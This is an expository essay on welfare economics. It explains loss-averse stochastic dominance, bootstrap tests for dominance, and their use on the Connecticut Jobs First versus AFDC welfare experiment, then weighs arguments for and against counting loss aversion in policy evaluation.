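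Someone who does this ignores whether a loss in one bracket coincides with a gain in another. Suppose one investment has an even chance of winning or losing $100, and a second always does the opposite, so the total is always zero. By the 1992 formula without probability weighting, each investment on its own is as bad as a sure loss of about $23. A person who puts them in separate brackets would rather lose $40 for certain than hold both. Ke and Zhang prove that when income sources can be correlated in any way, only people who in effect evaluate their total income always respect first-order dominance. When the sources are independent, people with several brackets can respect it too, but only if they have constant absolute risk aversion, the condition Rabin and Weizsäcker found for narrow bracketers.

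Ke and Zhang also ask whether such people would rather have their income from one source or from several independent ones, when the distribution of the total is the same. The answer differs for gains and losses. Suppose two independent sources each pay $100 or nothing at even odds. By the same formula, each is worth a sure $45.5, so the two are worth $91 when bracketed separately. A single source that pays nothing with probability ¼, $100 with probability ½ and $200 with probability ¼ has the same distribution of total income but is worth $95.5, so the person prefers it. If all these gains are turned into losses, the values become −$91 and −$95.5, and the person prefers the two separate sources.

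In Ke and Zhang's general result, people with more than one bracket always prefer a single source of gains, or are indifferent, if their risk aversion falls or stays constant as outcomes improve. For losses, risk aversion has to rise or stay constant as outcomes improve. The 1992 function meets the first requirement but not the second, because it implies the strongest taste for risk when losses are small. Only constant absolute risk aversion meets both, and people who have it are indifferent to the number of independent sources. If people share a value function whose risk aversion strictly falls as gains grow, those who divide their income into finer brackets have a stronger preference for a single source of gains.

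## Testing the rules on a welfare experiment, and whether planners should use them

The dominance conditions compare whole populations, but researchers usually have only samples. Even if one policy dominates another in the population, the sample curves will probably cross somewhere by chance. Researchers therefore have to test whether the crossings are larger than chance would produce.

### How to test for dominance

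Firpo and colleagues and Kobus and colleagues both start from the hypothesis that A dominates B and look for evidence against it. LASD has one condition on the chance of a loss and another on the net chance of a gain, and both groups measure how far A violates each condition at every amount x. To calculate the test statistic, they ignore negative values, which mean that A more than meets the condition, then square the positive values, add them up and take the square root.

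Statisticians often use the bootstrap to find out how large a total chance alone could produce. They draw new samples from the original one, with replacement, and see how much the statistic varies. The ordinary bootstrap fails here because the statistic excludes negative values.

Suppose that exactly half of all families would lose income under either policy. With 2,400 families in each group, the shares that lose income will typically differ by about 1.4 percentage points between the two groups, and A will look worse in half of all possible samples. But if A happens to look 1.4 points better in the original sample, the new samples will scatter around that difference, and A will look worse in only about 16% of them, compared with about 84% if it happens to look 1.4 points worse. A larger sample doesn't help, because the chance difference in the original sample and the scatter of the new ones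 shrink at the same rate.

One remedy is to subtract the original difference from each new one, so that the new differences scatter around zero. This is right where the two policies are equally good. Where A is much better, however, real samples would show no violations, while the adjusted differences would be positive half the time. Counting these would make genuine violations elsewhere look unremarkable. The researchers therefore count only the contact set, the amounts at which the two policies seem to be about equal. The whole procedure is:

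1. Calculate the statistic from the original sample.
2. Find the contact set.
3. Draw many new samples. In each, subtract the original differences and recalculate the statistic, counting only the contact set.
4. Reject dominance if very few of the new statistics are as large as the original one. Their share is the p-value.

The test depends on how close two quantities must be to count as "about equal." Kobus and colleagues allow a difference of up to 4 log(log n)/√n, where n is the number of families. With the 4,803 families in their data, this is about 12 percentage points when the quantities compared are shares of families, which is wide compared with a typical sampling error of 1.4 points. A wider margin can enlarge the contact set, the set of points treated as about equal, and a larger contact set makes the test less likely to reject dominance.

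(They also have to deal with ties. If A is clearly better everywhere, the statistic can be zero in the original sample and in every new one. None of the new values then exceeds the original, which would give a p-value of zero and look like a decisive rejection. Adding a tiny constant, such as a millionth, to each new value turns the p-value into 1.)

A rejection means that at least one value function in the class probably favours B. It doesn't identify that function or show that B dominates A. Failing to reject is even weaker evidence, because a test on a small enough sample would almost never reject.

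### The Connecticut experiment

Both teams tried their tests on the same welfare experiment. For six decades, Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC) was the main cash benefit for poor families in the United States. A 1996 law required every state to replace it with a programme that limited how long families could receive support. Connecticut's replacement, Jobs First, had the shortest time limit in the country, 21 months, but also the most generous treatment of earnings.

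Under AFDC's written rules, families who had received benefits for more than four months lost a dollar of benefits for each dollar they earned above a small allowance. In practice they lost about a third of a dollar. Under Jobs First, families kept the full benefit as long as they earned less than the poverty line.

MDRC, the research organisation that evaluated Jobs First, studied 4,803 families who were receiving or applying for welfare in New Haven and Manchester in 1996 and early 1997. The families were randomly assigned, 2,396 to Jobs First and 2,407 to AFDC. Over the next four years, the Jobs First group earned 7% more on average than the AFDC group. At the end of that period, 19% of the Jobs First group were on welfare, compared with 28% of the AFDC group.

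Bitler, Gelbach and Hoynes (2003), in *What Mean Impacts Miss*, looked at how the effects varied. Before the time limit could affect anyone, Jobs First raised average income by $296 a quarter, nearly three-quarters of it from higher benefits. Once it could, the average difference was only $10. More than half the Jobs First families reached the limit within four years, although caseworkers exempted some and gave others six-month extensions.

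The $10 average difference combines larger differences in both directions. Bitler and colleagues compared each percentile of income under Jobs First with the same percentile under AFDC. After the limit, they found no difference at the lowest 18 percentiles. At about 25 others, income was lower under Jobs First, in some cases by as much as $300 a quarter. Because average income was slightly higher under Jobs First, income must have been higher at some of the remaining percentiles.

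The programme may have changed families' ranks, so these differences aren't the gains and losses of particular families. But if income falls at any percentile, at least one family must be worse off than it would have been under AFDC.

### What the tests found

Firpo and colleagues measured each family's income change as the log of its average quarterly income after assignment minus the log of its average before. They used LASD to test whether Jobs First dominated AFDC on these changes, and first-order dominance to test whether it did so on income levels.

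| Hypothesis | Before the time limit | After the time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs First dominates on income changes (LASD) | Not rejected | Rejected |
| Jobs First dominates on income levels (first-order) | Not rejected | Not rejected |

The rejection held at every significance level. Firpo and colleagues concluded that taking loss aversion into account can change how a planner ranks policies.

Kobus and colleagues tested dominance in both directions using the six criteria that combine income changes with income levels. They drew 999 new samples for each test and checked a grid of 100 changes and 50 income levels.

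| Criterion | p-value for "Jobs First dominates" | p-value for "AFDC dominates" |
|---|---|---|
| LASBD | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| LASBD2 | 0.00 | 0.48 |
| IASD | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| IASD2 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| LIASD | 0.00 | 0.78 |
| LIASD2 | 0.00 | 0.42 |

The tests rejected dominance by Jobs First under every criterion and never rejected dominance by AFDC. Small losses were more common under Jobs First, perhaps because many families had been combining benefits with earnings and lost the benefits at the time limit. The advantages of Jobs First went mostly to families who had large gains and ended up with relatively high incomes.

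Some of the joint checks are stricter than necessary, so failing one doesn't prove that some planner would disagree with the ranking. But four of the six criteria require LASD on income changes, which Firpo and colleagues had already rejected on its own, so the case against dominance by Jobs First doesn't depend on those checks.

The case for AFDC is weaker. Kobus and colleagues see "strong evidence" that AFDC is socially preferred, but their tests show only that the data are compatible with its dominance. In the sample, the two distribution functions for income levels cross at about $2,300 a quarter. AFDC looks better below that point. Above it, the functions stay close and cross several more times.

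The tests can also miss real differences. Firpo and colleagues couldn't reject the hypothesis that income changes before the time limit had the same distribution under both programmes. Yet Bitler and colleagues found a rise of $296 a quarter in average income over that period, with a standard error of only $47.

### What loss aversion contributed

First-order dominance implies LASD, so rejecting LASD also means rejecting first-order dominance on changes. A researcher who compared income changes instead of income levels would also have concluded that Jobs First did not dominate, even without assuming loss aversion.

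The evidence favoring AFDC doesn't depend on loss aversion either. Kobus and colleagues report that AFDC comes close to first-order dominating Jobs First on changes, and acknowledge that their results for changes follow from this. If AFDC does dominate, everyone who prefers larger gains and smaller losses prefers it, including people who mind losses less than they enjoy gains. Loss aversion could have mattered if AFDC had brought fewer losses but also fewer gains.

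So the contrast in Firpo and colleagues' results comes from using changes instead of levels, and it is less striking than it looks. A family's change is its log income afterwards minus its log income before. Random assignment should give the two groups about the same average log income before, so the group with the better average change should also have the higher average afterwards. If AFDC first-order dominates on changes, then Jobs First cannot first-order dominate on levels, even if the test failed to reject that it does.

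Chance differences between the groups could weaken this argument. Bitler and colleagues found that the Jobs First group had earned less and relied more on welfare before assignment, and they reweighted the data to correct for this. However, Firpo and colleagues found no significant difference in total income before assignment. The most likely explanation is that the test on levels missed a difference that the test on changes detected.

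Logarithms also affect the comparison by turning changes into proportions, so halving an income counts as a loss of the same size as the gain from doubling it. A $300 fall therefore counts as a larger loss for a family with $1,000 than for one with $5,000, which helps explain how Jobs First could look worse on changes when average income in dollars was about the same. First-order dominance on levels gives the same answer in dollars and in logarithms, but dominance on changes may not. A rise from $500 to $1,000 is smaller in dollars than a rise from $4,000 to $4,800, but larger in logarithms.

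A planner can also object to Jobs First without considering gains and losses. Bitler and colleagues evaluated final incomes over the whole four years, varying how much extra weight they gave to the poor. A planner who cared only about the average would see an improvement of $127 a quarter after payroll tax. With logarithmic utility, the effect was slightly negative but not statistically significant. With a stronger concern for the poor, Jobs First reduced welfare by 3–4%.

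These figures treat each quarter separately, as if families could not save or borrow. When Bitler and colleagues averaged each family's income over the four years, the effect with logarithmic utility became slightly positive, and the 3–4% loss disappeared.

Neither calculation includes the cost of running the programmes. Jobs First cost $2,252 more per person over five years, mainly for services such as training and child care. Bitler and colleagues asked what would have happened if the state had kept AFDC and handed out the difference in costs, including the difference in benefits, as cash. Treating each quarter separately, they found that Jobs First did worse in every case except when the planner cared only about averages and valued a dollar of earnings at twice a dollar of benefits.

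The dominance tests omit these costs. The rejections also cover only income after the time limit, so they leave out the 21 months in which Jobs First families were better off. A planner choosing between the two programmes would need to count both the costs and those 21 months.

### Reasons to count losses

Policymakers may count losses because people feel them. Tversky and Kahneman argued in 1991 that someone choosing between policies needs a criterion and cannot disregard how people experience the results. Kobus and colleagues accept this argument. People judge their situation against a reference point, and a planner who ignores this claims to know better than they do what is good for them.

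The weight this gives to a loss depends on how long the loss hurts. If a family gets used to a lower income within a year, the extra pain of having lost something is temporary, although the family still has less to spend. LASD cannot separate these two effects because it assigns a single value to each change.

Losses also affect political support. Kobus and colleagues cite Caroline Freund and Çağlar Özden (2008), who used voters' loss aversion to explain why governments protect declining industries and why the protection lasts. Peter Edelman, a senior adviser to President Clinton, resigned in protest at the losses the 1996 welfare law might cause.

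This argument is better at predicting what governments will do than at showing what they should do. It also applies only weakly to Connecticut. Bitler and colleagues judged that welfare recipients had little political influence, so a government that counted losses only to keep its support could largely ignore their losses.

A third argument is the medical principle "first, do no harm". Firpo and colleagues mention the economist Gregory Mankiw, who applied it to the minimum wage in 2014, arguing that a higher minimum would disrupt voluntary agreements between workers and employers. They also mention Nir Eyal's account of why American and European authorities refused to let researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test Covid-19 vaccines. This example also shows a drawback of the principle, because the refusal protected a few volunteers but delayed vaccines that could have helped a great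 many people.

The principle fits the Connecticut tests poorly in any case, because they measure changes from a family's past income. Suppose a family's income would have risen by $1,000 under AFDC but rises by only $200 under Jobs First. Jobs First has made the family worse off, but its income change counts as a gain. A family whose main earner falls ill may lose income under either programme, and this counts as a loss though neither programme caused it. Anyone who wants to avoid harm needs to know what each family would have had under the other programme, which no experiment can observe.

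### Reasons for doubt

Loss aversion may be a mistake. In a 2018 review that Kobus and colleagues quote, Ted O'Donoghue and Charles Sprenger ask "first and foremost" whether feelings of gain and loss should count in judgements of welfare. A theory can predict what people choose without showing that the choice is good for them. If people regret their caution once they understand the odds, a planner who copies that caution repeats their mistake.

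Reck and Seibold (2023), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, leave open whether loss aversion is a mistake or a genuine preference. They calculate a policy's effect on welfare under each assumption and check whether the answer changes. Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck (2022) took a similar approach to default options.

Their application is retirement in Germany, where far more people retire exactly at the official "normal" age than financial incentives can explain. Workers seem to treat retiring after that age as a loss of leisure. Raising the normal age by a year increases welfare whether loss aversion is a mistake or a genuine preference, at least in a simple model without diminishing sensitivity. If it is a mistake, people had been retiring too early, and the change brings them closer to the age that suits them best. If it is a genuine preference, they feel less of a loss because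 they now expect less leisure.

To set payments for retiring later, a planner has to decide whether loss aversion is a mistake or a genuine preference. Large payments are a good way to correct loss aversion if it is a mistake, but they distort people's decisions and reduce welfare if it is genuine. Raising the normal retirement age doesn't require the planner to take a position on this.

Taken literally, the simple model implies that the normal retirement age should be as high as possible. Reck and Seibold regard this result as extreme and show that it can reverse if workers also have a reference point for consumption. In the version published in 2026, they claim a benefit only for local increases. The underlying problem arises whenever planners count felt losses in full, because a government could then raise welfare just by lowering people's expectations.

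Giving losses more weight than gains also favours whatever arrangement already exists. Firpo and colleagues' policy of reshuffling four incomes brings gains of 3 and 1 and two losses of 2. A planner who gives losses twice the weight of gains values it at (4 − 8)/4 = −1 per person and rejects it. If the reshuffling had already happened, undoing it would also bring total gains of 4 and total losses of 4, so the planner would reject that too.

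By contrast, the planner with v(x) = x³, who welcomes the reshuffling, would want to repeat it every year, because it leaves the same four incomes and only changes who has them. Nobody is likely to hold this view, but LASD has to allow for it.

A planner who looks only at final incomes does not care if people swap incomes with each other. Economists often justify this with the "veil of ignorance", the idea that a fair judge should not know which position in society they will occupy. Bitler and colleagues summarize this idea as "names don't matter". In their view, a measure based on final incomes should rank two policies equally if they produce the same total welfare, even if one helps everybody and the other helps one person while hurting everyone else.

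James Heckman and other critics reply that it matters who gains and who loses, because people support or oppose a policy according to what it does to them. Indifference to reshuffling is also hard to defend to a family that has just lost its income to a neighbour. But a planner can object to reshuffling without assuming loss aversion. Families have rents and debts based on their old incomes, and a sudden fall can force them to sell a car or move house. These costs reduce what families can afford over time, so a planner can measure them directly.

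### Rankings that survive the disagreement

Some rankings hold whether or not planners should count loss aversion. The class of value functions for LASD includes v(x) = x, which gives gains and losses equal weight, and every weighted average of that function and a more loss-averse one. If A dominates B under LASD, planners who evaluate income changes therefore agree on A whether they give loss aversion full weight, some weight or none.

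They may still disagree with a planner who evaluates final incomes and cares most about the poor. The LIASD criterion also covers this planner if we drop its rule about signs. Its value functions can then depend on final income, income changes or both, and a policy must pass a check on each.

If AFDC dominates under LIASD, which the data don't rule out, planners on both sides of the dispute should prefer its effects on families' incomes. They could still disagree about the programmes as a whole, because the criterion leaves out what each one costs and whether income from work is better than income from benefits.
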